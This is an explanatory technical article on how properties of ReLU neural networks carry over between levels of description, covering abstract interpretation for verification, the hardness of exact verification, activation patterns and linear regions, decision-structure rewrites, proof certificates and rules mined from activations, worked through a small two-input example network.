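# Describing a neural network at several levels of abstraction, and which properties survive the move between them

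## What a level of description is, and what it means for a property to survive

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, made of many small arithmetic steps. Anyone reasoning about a network has to choose how much of that arithmetic to keep. A researcher can record every intermediate number for a given input, keep only a range for each number, note which units switched on, or analyse a smaller network in place of the original. They can also study only one part of the network, or replace the whole with a short algorithm. Each of these choices is a level of description. All but the first lose information, so a fact established at one level may fail at another. Researchers in formal verification try to prove that a system meets a stated requirement, while those in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what computation the internal parts of a trained network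 carry out. Both groups use the word "abstraction" for their coarser descriptions, but they mean different things by it.

### What the network computes

The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a layer as a matrix of weights A, a list of biases b and an activation function. Given an input list x, the layer computes A·x + b and applies the function to the result. Each row of A holds one neuron's weights. The neuron's weighted sum plus its bias is its pre-activation, and the function's output is its activation. In a ReLU network the function is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces the rest with zero. The last layer usually omits this function. A neuron is on when its pre-activation is above zero and off otherwise. A feedforward network is a chain of such layers with no loops, each taking the previous layer's output as its input.

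One very small network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

The two pre-activations are negatives of each other, so at most one neuron is on at a time, and y equals |x1 − x2|. The network classifies the input as "different" if y exceeds 0.5 and as "same" otherwise. For the input (0.9, 0.2), the pre-activations are 0.7 and −0.7, the activations are 0.7 and 0, and the output is 0.7, so the class is "different".

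Those numbers are the exact description for one input. A description by ranges covers all inputs, but gives only the interval [0, 1] for both h1 and h2. The activation pattern at (0.9, 0.2) is "h1 on, h2 off", and every input with x1 > x2 shares it. For those inputs, one part of the network, h1, gives the right output by itself. A symbolic description of the whole network would be "the distance between the inputs". These levels can't all be ranked in a single order from fine to coarse, because they lose different information. The activation pattern shows which input is larger but doesn't determine the class, since (0.5, 0.4) has the same pattern as (0.9, 0.2) and the opposite class. The distance is enough to determine the class, but it leaves out which input is larger.

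### Abstraction maps and the way back

Verification researchers formalise these ideas using abstract interpretation, a theory of sound approximation for computer programs. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the theory to a 1977 paper by Cousot and Cousot. It requires two functions: an abstraction map α, which takes a set of detailed states to a coarser description, and a concretisation map γ, which takes a coarse description back to the set of all detailed states it allows.

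Suppose the inputs in the running example range over the whole unit square. The pairs (h1, h2) that the network can produce then form an L shape, since one neuron takes any value from 0 to 1 while the other stays at zero. If the coarse descriptions are ranges, α turns the L into "h1 in [0, 1], h2 in [0, 1]". Applying γ gives back a full square, which contains the whole L but also states that no input produces, such as the corner (1, 1). *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) makes this containment the condition for soundness, so every set c of detailed states must lie inside γ(α(c)).

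In most presentations, α and γ must also form a Galois connection. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) defines this to mean that α(c) ≤ a exactly when c ≤ γ(a), for every set c and every coarse description a, where ≤ can be read as "fits inside". For boxes, this means that the tightest box around a set fits inside a given box exactly when the set itself does. The soundness condition follows by setting a = α(c). Then α(c) ≤ a is trivially true, so c fits inside γ(α(c)). The definition also makes α(c) the tightest description of c, since it fits inside any other that covers c. Some families of shapes may have no tightest member around a given set. For example, a disc has no smallest enclosing polygon, because one can always cut off a corner. Analyses with such shapes use only γ, which is enough for soundness.

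A verifier applies this one layer at a time. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that has an abstract version of each layer, which takes a coarse description of the layer's inputs and returns a coarse description covering every output they could produce. If the true values entering a layer lie within the first description, the true values leaving it lie within the second, so containment holds through each layer to the final output. The final description is called an over-approximation because it always contains the true output but may be much too broad, since each layer can add impossible states to those it received.

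### The transfer rule, and why it runs one way

Let f be the network, P a set of inputs and Q a set of forbidden outputs. Let F(x) be the set of outputs that the abstract description allows for input x. (If the analysis yields one set for all of P, F(x) is that set for every x in P.) Suppose that, for every x in P, F(x) contains f(x) and has no outputs in common with Q.

1. Take any x in P. By the first assumption, f(x) is in F(x).
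2. By the second assumption, nothing in F(x) is in Q.
3. So f(x) is not in Q, and since x was arbitrary, f never enters Q on P.

Nearly every guarantee in neural network verification that relies on an abstraction is an instance of these three lines. The first assumption is the hard one to establish. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) uses it as the definition of over-approximation and points out that most methods for compressing a network do not guarantee it. In the running example, suppose someone drops h2 and analyses g(x) = ReLU(x1 − x2) instead of f. The two networks agree on every input with x1 ≥ x2, and it is easy to prove that g never exceeds 0.5 as long as x1 is at most 0.5. But f outputs 1 at (0, 1), so the bound does not hold for f, and comparing the networks on any number of inputs with x1 ≥ x2 would not reveal this.

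The converse of the rule fails, because F(x) may meet Q even though f never enters it. A violation that appears in the abstract description but cannot occur in the network is called a spurious counterexample. If both inputs lie in [0, 0.2], interval arithmetic puts each activation between 0 and 0.2 and their sum between 0 and 0.4, which proves the class "same" for the whole region. If the inputs range over [0, 0.4] instead, the same calculation puts y between 0 and 0.8, which crosses the threshold, although the true output never exceeds 0.4. This violation is spurious because it requires both neurons to be on, and no input turns both on.

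Urban (2025) illustrates abstraction with a shopping bill in the lecture slides *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*. Four items cost €9.95, €35.85, €24.95 and €4.85, for a total of €75.60. Rounding each price up gives €10, €40, €25 and €5, for a total of €80. From the rounded total, a shopper can tell that €80 is enough, but not that €78 is also enough.

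A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always either proves the property or finds a real violation. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) uses "complete verification" for methods that encode the network exactly as a system of constraints, and "approximate verification" for those that rely on abstraction. When an approximate verifier fails to prove a property, the property may still hold. The user can then search for an input that violates it, or refine the abstraction and try again.

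### Four kinds of property

Whether a property survives depends on its logical form as much as on the abstraction. The transfer rule covers universal properties, such as "no input in this region is 'different'". Robustness around one particular image is also a universal property, because the image and its class are fixed and every nearby input must get that class.

Existential properties survive less well. Even if F(x) meets the set of outputs above 0.5, it does not follow that "some input in P gets the class 'different'"; on the region [0, 0.4] × [0, 0.4], the first was true and the second was false. The 2018 survey reports that methods based on abstract interpretation can verify bounds on outputs but cannot verify reachability. An abstraction can suggest a candidate input, which can be checked with one run of the original network. Sometimes, though, the abstract counterexample is only an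 internal state, like h1 = h2 = 0.4 above, and someone has to search for a corresponding input. No recheck is necessary if the whole of F(x) lies in the target set for a single x, because f(x) then does as well. Properties that mix universal and existential forms have the same problem. Surjectivity, which Bollig sets as an exercise, requires an input for every output value, and an output set that is too large can make a network look surjective when it is not.

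Many requirements compare two inputs. Bollig's list includes fairness (two applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision) and robustness over a whole set of inputs rather than for one fixed image. Monotonicity, the requirement that the output never falls as some input rises, also compares two inputs. For such requirements, a separate output set for each input may be useless even when both sets are exact. In the running example, suppose x2 is fixed at 0, x1 ranges over [0, 0.9], and we want to know whether raising x1 by 0.1 can lower y. It can't, because y always rises by 0.1. But the output ranges, which are exactly [0, 0.9] before the change and [0.1, 1] after it, don't rule out a fall from 0.9 to 0.1, because they don't record which value before the change goes with which value after it.

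The usual fix is to treat the pair of inputs as one object. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) describes self-composition, in which two copies of the network run side by side on the joint input (x, x′). A comparison of two inputs then becomes a universal property of the doubled network, and a counterexample is a pair of runs. The transfer rule applies again, provided the abstraction covers pairs and preserves the relevant information about them. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) preserves it by adding a range for the difference between each neuron's values in the two runs. In the example, the difference in h1 is exactly 0.1 and the difference in h2 is 0, which is enough to answer the question. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) extends the idea to as many as 50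 runs at once on networks that read handwritten digits. Its method proved more than either of two baseline methods did in every setting tested.

Bollig also lists a comparison that checks whether two networks pick the same class on every input in a set. If they do, the smaller network can safely replace the larger one as a classifier. This agreement only guarantees that facts about the chosen classes carry over, so a bound on the smaller network's numerical output may not hold for the larger one.

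Probabilistic and average-case properties survive as bounds. If f(x) always lies in F(x), the probability that f(x) is in Q is at most the probability that F(x) meets Q, and at least the probability that F(x) lies wholly inside Q. For example, if x1 and x2 are drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the true probability of "different" is 0.25. If F(x) is the true output plus or minus 0.1, the abstraction bounds that probability between 0.16 and 0.36, the chances that |x1 − x2| exceeds 0.6 and 0.4. It also bounds the average output to within 0.1 of its true value, one third. These bounds require an output set for each input, or at least for each of many small regions whose probabilities are known. A single output set for the whole input region will typically include outputs from both classes, which leaves the probability anywhere between 0 and 1.

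A stand-in that is accurate most of the time still supports probabilistic claims, even without containment. If a smaller network picks the same class as the original on 99% of inputs from some distribution, the two differ by at most one percentage point in how often they choose any given class. This doesn't guarantee that they agree on any particular input, or that the bound holds for a different distribution.

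### Why anyone accepts the loss

In principle, many properties of a ReLU network can be checked without moving to a more abstract description, although running time is an obstacle. Bollig shows that an algorithm can decide every property expressible with linear inequalities, logical connectives and quantifiers over real numbers, including properties that compare inputs or networks. The proof replaces each neuron with a formula that has two cases, where z is the value passed to the ReLU. Either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z > 0 and the output is z.

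The basic existential question is whether some permitted input leads to an output in a given set. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that this question is NP-complete. This means that a correct "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, but no known algorithm finds such certificates quickly in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. The original proof used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that a suitable input could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off choice of each neuron. Once those choices are fixed, the network is a plain linear function, and linear programming can find a suitable input, or show there is none, in polynomial time. The difficulty is the number of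 possible combinations of choices, up to 2ⁿ for n neurons. The universal question, whether every permitted input leads to an output outside the set, is the complement, so it is coNP-complete, and a correct "no" has the short certificate. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, notes that one witness is enough to show that a network is unsafe, while showing that it is safe requires an inequality that holds for every permitted input.

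The running example is the building block of one hardness proof. Given a graph, the proof assigns each vertex an input between 0 and 1 and puts one copy of the example on each edge, so the network outputs the sum of |xi − xj| over all edges. If every input is 0 or 1, this sum counts the edges that run between the zeros and the ones. Soltanalian notes that intermediate values cannot do better, because the sum is convex in each input when the others are fixed, so moving that input to one of its endpoints gives a sum at least as large. The largest possible output is therefore the size of the graph's maximum cut, which is NP-hard to compute. For a triangle the answer is 2, but bounding each edge separately by 1 gives 3, which shows how abstraction can loosen a bound. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, use a version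 with weighted edges to show that the universal question is coNP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output number, over any input region that contains an open set.

Several natural restrictions do not make the problem easier. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that the existential question stays NP-complete with only four neurons per layer, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks with a single input number. Having both few inputs and few layers does make the problem easier, because the network then has fewer linear pieces to check. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that checking the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method, under a standard conjecture about how hard satisfiability problems are. The time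 this takes grows roughly like n^((ℓ−1)d), for ℓ layers, n neurons and d inputs. Soltanalian shows, again under a standard assumption, that some networks stay hard after small random noise is added to every weight, so the hardness need not depend on exactly balanced weights.

These are worst-case results. They rule out a method that is both exact and fast on every network. Soltanalian states explicitly that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard, and complete verifiers do settle many practical instances. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a choice between a complete verifier, which takes exponential time in the worst case, and an incomplete one, which runs in polynomial time on a relaxed problem but sometimes returns no answer.

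### The other meaning of "abstraction"

In verification, the sense used so far, an abstraction can be imprecise but must include the true value. In interpretability, an abstraction is usually a simpler algorithm that the researcher hypothesises the network carries out, along with a mapping from the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. It gives one definite value where a verifier's abstraction gives a set, and it can be wrong. The concretisation often differs too, returning one representative internal state for each value of a high-level variable. Researchers test the abstraction differently, by comparing the two levels on sample inputs. In causal abstraction, they also check that forcing a variable to a new value has matching effects at both levels.

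Two small networks in Bollig's notes, each with two inputs and three hidden neurons, show how the senses differ. One computes the maximum of its inputs exactly, as a short calculation confirms. The other has less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and −0.1, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. "It takes the maximum" is a fair explanation of those three results, but it fails as a container for all of them because none is exactly the maximum. Widening the explanation to "the maximum, give or take ε" would make it an over-approximation, and the transfer rule would apply, but only after someone had proved that the margin holds for every input in the region of interest. That region has to be bounded, because when x1 is 0 and x2 grows, the output falls short of the maximum by about 0.28% of x2, so no fixed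 ε covers the whole plane.

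## On/off activation patterns and the linear pieces they select

A ReLU network is nonlinear only because its neurons switch on and off. If we fix which neurons are on, each layer computes weighted sums plus constants, and the layers together compute a single affine function, which is a matrix times the input plus a constant vector. Each activation pattern therefore selects one affine function, which matches the network on every input that produces the pattern. Those inputs make up the pattern's activation region.

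### From a pattern to a formula

Write s for a neuron's pre-activation and z for its activation. The two cases of the ReLU then become two sets of constraints:

on: z = s and s ≥ 0
off: z = 0 and s ≤ 0

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, combines these constraints with the equations that define each s as a weighted sum. For a fixed pattern, the constraints and equations are all linear, so the solutions that satisfy all of them form a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape that may extend to infinity. Each point consists of an input and all the internal values. Dropping the internal values leaves a polyhedron of inputs. Together, the polyhedra for all patterns describe the network exactly.

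The affine function comes from a short recursion, which Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, set out. Let layer ℓ have weights Aℓ and biases bℓ, and let Dℓ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of the layer that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying by Dℓ has the same effect as the ReLU. Start with C₁ = A₁ and d₁ = b₁, and continue with

Cℓ = Aℓ · Dℓ₋₁ · Cℓ₋₁
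dℓ = Aℓ · Dℓ₋₁ · dℓ₋₁ + bℓ

The pre-activations of layer ℓ are then Cℓ·x + dℓ, which at the last layer is the output. The same expressions give the boundaries of the region, since each hidden neuron's row must be at least zero if the neuron is on and at most zero if it is off.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a two-layer example of the recursion. The inputs are u and v, and the first layer computes a1 = ReLU(u), a2 = ReLU(v) and a3 = ReLU(−v). The second computes c1 = ReLU(−a1 + a2 − a3), c2 = ReLU(a2) and c3 = ReLU(a3), and the output is c1 − c2 + c3. Suppose a3 and c3 are off and the other four neurons are on. Then u and v are both positive, and the first layer outputs u, v and 0. The second layer's pre-activations are therefore v − u, v and 0, so c1 is on only if v > u. On the wedge where v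 > u > 0, the network outputs (v − u) − v = −u.

In the running example, A₁ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), A₂ is (1, 1), and there are no biases. The results for the four conceivable patterns are as follows.

| h1, h2 | Requirement | Formula for y | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | x1 − x2 > 0, x2 − x1 ≤ 0 | x1 − x2 | x1 > x2 |
| off, on | x1 − x2 ≤ 0, x2 − x1 > 0 | x2 − x1 | x2 > x1 |
| off, off | x1 − x2 ≤ 0, x2 − x1 ≤ 0 | 0 | x1 = x2 |
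| on, on | x1 − x2 > 0, x2 − x1 > 0 | 0 | none |

The recursion produces a formula for any on/off pattern, even (on, on), which no input reaches. Finding out whether a pattern can occur requires checking the inequalities.

The table uses strict inequalities for neurons that are on, because "on" means a pre-activation above zero. Gokavarapu's constraints let a pre-activation of exactly zero count as either on or off, which suits linear programming. Under that convention, every input on the diagonal x1 = x2 satisfies all four patterns, including (on, on). The overlap causes no conflict because all four formulas give 0 there. Gokavarapu proves that, in general, two patterns overlap only where every neuron on which they differ has a pre-activation of exactly zero.

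### What the bits lose, and what the weights restore

The pattern alone determines whether y is above zero, which it is for (on, off) and (off, on) but not for (off, off). The pattern doesn't determine the class, because it includes the sign of each pre-activation but not its size. For example, (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0) are both (on, off).

Someone who knows the weights as well as the activation pattern can compute the output exactly inside the region. For (on, off), the output is x1 − x2, so the set F(x) in the transfer rule contains only f(x). Existential properties and comparisons between two inputs in the region then carry over along with universal properties. For example, x1 − x2 > 0.5 has a solution in the region, and any solution there is a real input of class "different". These results hold only inside the region. At (0, 1), which is outside it, the formula gives −1, while the network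 outputs 1. Rules that mention only the on/off bits, such as those researchers mine from trained networks, still need separate proof.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that every activation region is convex, so if two inputs share a pattern, every input on the straight line between them shares it too. This helps with proofs because the network's output changes linearly along that line, so a bound on the output that holds at both ends also holds in between.

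### How many patterns occur

A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible on/off patterns, but when it has few inputs, most of them cannot occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line. These lines cut the plane into pieces, which are the only regions with any area. Ten lines in general position make 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 pieces, compared with 1,024 possible patterns. In the running example, both neurons switch along the same line, so only two regions have area.

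A small weight change can break that coincidence. Suppose the second neuron computes ReLU(1.01·x2 − x1) instead. The input (0.905, 0.9) now turns both neurons on, with activations 0.005 and 0.004, so changing one weight by 1% has made the unreachable pattern reachable. The output changes only slightly, from 0.005 to 0.009. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, explain when this can happen in networks without biases. With one hidden layer, the set of patterns stays the same under all sufficiently small weight changes exactly when every group of r rows of the first weight matrix is linearly independent, where r is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of hidden neurons. The running example doesn't meet this condition because one row is the negative of the other. They also prove that, at any depth, the weights for which the pattern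 set is unstable have measure zero, so random weights would almost never be among them. The theorem doesn't give a bound on how small the changes must be for a particular network.

In deeper networks, the switching lines bend where they meet those of earlier layers, and the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. But Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed that for random weights and biases, under conditions on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (T·N)ᵈ/d!, where N is the number of neurons, d is the number of inputs and T is a constant. Depth does not appear in this bound. With one input, the reason is that a new region starts only where some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero, and random weights of moderate size rarely make a pre-activation swing back and forth across zero many times.

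For three layers of 32 neurons and a plane of inputs, the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, against 2⁹⁶ possible on/off patterns. Their experiments suggested that training does not change the number of regions much. Even when they trained such networks to memorise random labels, a task where more regions should help, the count never grew beyond a small multiple of its starting value.

The number of patterns is "surprisingly few" only when the network has few inputs. When a network has no more neurons than inputs, the bound becomes 2ᴺ, which rules out no patterns. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, and Hanin and Rolnick counted regions for it only along lines and planes through the input space. A low count on a plane helps someone verify behaviour on that plane, but it does not give a short list of patterns for all the images near a given digit.

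Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) reports experiments in which even fewer patterns were occupied after training than estimated in 2019. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 analysis of trained networks in which many regions had nearly the same affine function, so even an accurate count of regions can overstate how nonlinear a network is in practice.

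Different patterns can also select the same function. Of the 64 possible patterns for the six-neuron network above, seven occur, five of those cover an area, and those five select only three different functions. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) treats activation regions and linear pieces as coinciding for all but a measure-zero set of weights. That seems too strong, because Hanin and Rolnick had already noted that regions merge when a whole layer is off. For example, if a network computes h = ReLU(x) and then g = ReLU(−h − 1), the neuron g is always off. The output is therefore the same constant on both sides of the point where h switches, and this remains true under small changes to the weights.

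Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of a "linear region" in the literature, so two published counts may not measure the same thing. Under all six, counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which makes a fast general method very unlikely. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether the network has more than one region is NP-hard.

For some purposes it is enough to know which patterns are likely. Chaudhari and Moura derive the probability of each pattern when the inputs follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and from that the distribution of the output. On a toy two-class problem with a 12-neuron network, they calculated error rates of 14.49% and 8.76% for the two classes, compared with 13.10% and 9.78% from simulation on the data. For an MNIST classifier with 48 hidden neurons, they built lists of likely patterns by fixing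 a neuron as on or off if its probability of being on fell outside a chosen range, and letting the other neurons vary. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, the lists covered 1% to 16% of the test images, depending on the digit. With a range of 0.1 to 0.9, they covered 63% to 100%. Such a list can support a claim about how often something happens, but it can support a universal claim only if it includes every pattern that occurs in the region of interest.

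### Rewriting the whole network as a decision structure

Anyone who can list all the patterns can replace the network with the list. *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) does this with typed affine decision structures, or TADS. A TADS resembles a decision tree in which each inner node tests a linear inequality on the input and each leaf holds an affine function. "Typed" means that the numbers of inputs and outputs must match when structures are combined.

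One way to build a TADS is symbolic execution, which runs the network on symbols instead of numbers and branches at every ReLU. In the running example, the first test is x1 − x2 > 0. If it is true, h2 must be off, so the construction removes the redundant test for h2, and with it the unreachable (on, on) path. The leaf on that branch is x1 − x2. If the test is false, the output is x2 − x1, or 0 on the diagonal. Since x2 − x1 is also 0 there, one leaf can cover both cases. The resulting TADS is "if x1 > x2, output x1 − x2; otherwise, output x2 − x1".

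Because the TADS computes the same function as the network, any property of the input-output function holds for one exactly when it holds for the other. TADS can also be added, scaled and composed. Subtracting one network's TADS from another's gives a structure that is zero everywhere if the two networks are equivalent, and otherwise shows on which inputs they differ and by how much. In the worst case, the size of a TADS grows exponentially with the size of the network. A function can also have more than one TADS, so two equivalent networks may yield structures that look different.

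Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023), in *The power of typed affine decision structures*, tested the approach on MNIST classifiers with five layers of ten neurons, to see whether small changes to an image could change how it was classified. When all 784 pixels were allowed to vary, the structures became too large for all but very small networks. So they first compressed the images with principal component analysis, which describes each image by its position along the few directions in which the data vary most.

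| Directions kept | Accuracy | Nodes in the TADS around one image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 51 |
| 6 | about 74% | about 4,600 |
| no compression | 91% | not built |

With four more directions, the structure had about ninety times as many nodes, but the two structures were built around different images, so dimension may not account for all of the difference. An accuracy of 74% is poor for an MNIST classifier, and the classifier with two directions is worse. Nolte and colleagues found that about a tenth of the original dimensions is enough for 90% accuracy, but they report no TADS with that many dimensions.

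If the original network is left unchanged and the search covers only changes along the chosen directions, any misclassified image it finds is a genuine violation, but finding none doesn't rule out violations from other changes. Nolte and colleagues get a proof by making the compression part of the classifier. If each pixel changes by at most ε, the position along any of their directions changes by at most 20ε, so robustness to shifts of up to 0.3 in the compressed space implies robustness to changes of up to 0.015 in every pixel. The converse fails because a violation within 0.3 may correspond only to larger pixel changes. The guarantee applies to the compressed classifier, not to the 91% one.

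Schlüter's dissertation *Towards Formal Explainability* (2025) extends the construction to convolutional networks and residual connections, and uses the resulting trees to analyse fairness as well as robustness.

### Patterns in checkable proofs

A user who accepts a verifier's report that "no violation exists" is trusting a large program. With activation patterns, the verifier can attach evidence that a much simpler program can check. Within one pattern everything is linear, so any true bound on the output follows from adding multiples of the known inequalities, and the multipliers serve as the proof.

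A good test is the region with both inputs in [0, 0.4], where interval arithmetic failed to prove the class "same". Going through the patterns succeeds:

1. For (on, off), y = x1 − x2. Adding x1 ≤ 2/5 and −x2 ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 2/5.
2. For (off, on), the same argument works with the inputs swapped.
3. For (off, off) and (on, on), the formula gives y = 0.

So y never exceeds 2/5, and every input in the region gets the class "same". The proof does not need to show that (on, on) is unreachable, because the formula for that pattern also keeps y at or below 2/5 throughout the region.

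Gokavarapu calls such a list of multipliers an entailment certificate. A similar list, called a Farkas certificate, shows that a set of constraints has no solution. Its multipliers are non-negative and make the inequalities add up to an impossible statement. In case 1, suppose y could reach 1/2, which means −x1 + x2 ≤ −1/2. Adding this to the two inequalities already used gives 0 ≤ −1/10. The checker only multiplies and adds fractions, so rounding errors or bugs in the solver that found the multipliers cannot make it accept an invalid proof about the stated constraints.

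Gokavarapu proves that a Farkas certificate never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers, where d is the number of variables. Each certificate can be short, but a complete proof has to cover every pattern that might occur, and there may be exponentially many. Certificates can also reduce this number. For a neuron with s = −2x − 1/5 and x between 0 and 1, two multipliers prove that s is at most −1/5, so the neuron is always off and half of the patterns are ruled out. Verifiers that split on neuron phases rely on the same kind of reduction. Gokavarapu demonstrates the certificates on fragments of one or two neurons and does not show how large the proofs become for trained networks.

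*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies pattern regions to systems that change over time, such as robots. A network h, the certificate, marks out a supposedly safe set, the states where h is at least zero, and the aim is to prove that the system never leaves it. In each region h is affine with a fixed slope w. Ren and colleagues prove that the system stays inside the set exactly when, at the boundary h = 0, its direction of motion never points against w in any region that the boundary properly crosses or runs along. Because this condition is necessary as well as sufficient, a failed check refutes the certificate. Their algorithm finds one of these boundary regions and then moves from neighbour to neighbour, so it can ignore regions away from the boundary. Some earlier methods assigned the ReLU a derivative at the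 point where it switches, which Ren and colleagues point out isn't rigorous because no derivative exists there.

### When the activation function is smooth

Hanin and Rolnick extend activation patterns from the ReLU to any activation function made of straight segments by recording which segment each neuron is on. The regions stay convex and the formula on each stays exact. A smooth function such as the sigmoid has no straight segments, so there is no finite list of affine functions to select from. Nolte and colleagues state that their method cannot cover sigmoid or softmax, and Gokavarapu leaves nonlinear activations to future work. For smooth functions, the usual replacement is to compute a range for each pre-activation and bound the curve from above and below with straight lines over that range.

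Replacing ReLU(z) in the running example with the smooth function ln(1 + e^(10z))/10, which stays close to it but rounds off the corner, makes the piecewise-linear description approximate. Both activations are now always above zero, so "on" and "off" can only refer to the sign of the pre-activation. On the diagonal the output is about 0.139 instead of 0. The error shrinks quickly away from the diagonal, and when the inputs differ by 0.7, the output is 0.7002. But near the threshold even a small error can change the class. For (0.499, 0), the formula x1 − x2 gives "same", while the smooth network outputs about 0.5004, which gives "different". In deeper layers the regions also change shape, because a later neuron's pre-activation is no longer an affine function of the input and its switching boundary becomes a curve.

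A guarantee is still possible if the error has a proven bound. In this example, the smooth output is always between |x1 − x2| and |x1 − x2| + 0.139. This interval is an over-approximation, so the one-way transfer rule applies again. The class must be "same" if the inputs differ by at most 0.36, and "different" if they differ by more than 0.5. For differences in between, the interval alone cannot determine the class.

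## Rules and explanations stated as activation patterns

A full activation pattern fixes the state of every neuron, so its region is often very small. A rule built from the full pattern of one input may hold only for that input and a few near copies, as *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out. Rules that cover many inputs have to leave most neurons free. One way to do this is to put conditions on a single layer and ignore the others. The result is a layer property:

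for every input x, if σ(Fₗ(x)) holds, then P(F(x)) holds

Here F is the network, Fₗ(x) is the list of activations at layer l, σ is a condition on some of those activations, and P is a condition on the output. The condition σ can be a partial on/off pattern ("neuron 4 on, neuron 7 off") or a list of thresholds ("neuron 4 at least 0.6"). A layer property is a claim about all inputs, so a single counterexample refutes it.

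In the running example, "if h1 is on, then y is above zero" is a true layer property. "If h1 is on, the class is 'different'" is false, because (0.5, 0.4) turns h1 on but gets the class "same". "If h1 is at least 0.6, the class is 'different'" is true, because h2 is never negative and so can't lower the sum.

The condition σ picks out a convex set of activations at its layer, but the matching inputs may form several separate pieces. If we treat y as a neuron in a further layer, the condition "y > 0.5" is an interval, but the inputs that satisfy it fill two opposite corners of the unit square. Adding the pattern of the earlier neurons, "h1 on, h2 off", leaves one corner. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* shows that, in general, adding the pattern of the earlier neurons gives a convex input region, so a layer property groups together many rules about such regions. The paper also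 warns against choosing a layer too close to the output. For example, "y > 0.5" covers every input of class "different" only because it defines that class.

Layer properties can also split a long proof in two. To prove that every input satisfying A leads to an output satisfying B, it is enough to prove that A implies a layer property σ on the first part of the network and that σ implies B on the rest. This method is sound, but it can fail to prove a true property. In the running example, "if h1 and h2 are both at most 0.5, the class is 'same'" is true because h1 and h2 are never both on. A verifier that analyses only the last layer must allow h1 = h2 = 0.5, which gives y = 1 and a spurious counterexample.

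### Learning rules from recorded activations

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that finds layer properties from data. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record the activations at a chosen layer, either as numbers or as on/off bits.
2. Label each input according to the output condition of interest, such as the predicted digit.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the label from the activations.
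4. Keep every path that ends in a pure leaf, where all the training inputs have the same label. The tests along the path form σ.
5. Measure each rule on held-out inputs.
6. For a given label, take the rule with the most support, meaning the number of training inputs that satisfy it, and try to prove it with the verifier Marabou.

Gopinath and colleagues give three rules for a small MNIST classifier whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that have the predicted label, and its recall is the share of inputs with that label that satisfy it. Step 4 guarantees that every rule has 100% precision on the training data, so that figure is not evidence that the rule holds on other inputs.

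| Rule predicts | Conditions | Support | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a correct "2" | on/off, 32-neuron layer | 917 | 15.66% | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| a correct "5" | thresholds, 10-neuron layer | 4,332 | 80.86% | 100% | 78.18% |
| a wrong answer | thresholds, 32-neuron layer | 54 | 50.29% | 80% | 30% |

About one in nineteen of the held-out images that satisfied the first rule was not a correctly classified 2, so the rule is false as a universal statement about correct classification. The rule also fails to cover more than four fifths of the 2s that the network classifies correctly.

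A verifier couldn't have proved that statement anyway, because it has no access to the true labels of unseen images and can only check that the network outputs "2". Gopinath and colleagues faced the same problem with a network that predicts sound levels. They wanted to prove that its error stays below 0.192, but instead set up a check that its output stays within 0.192 of the range seen among the supporting training inputs.

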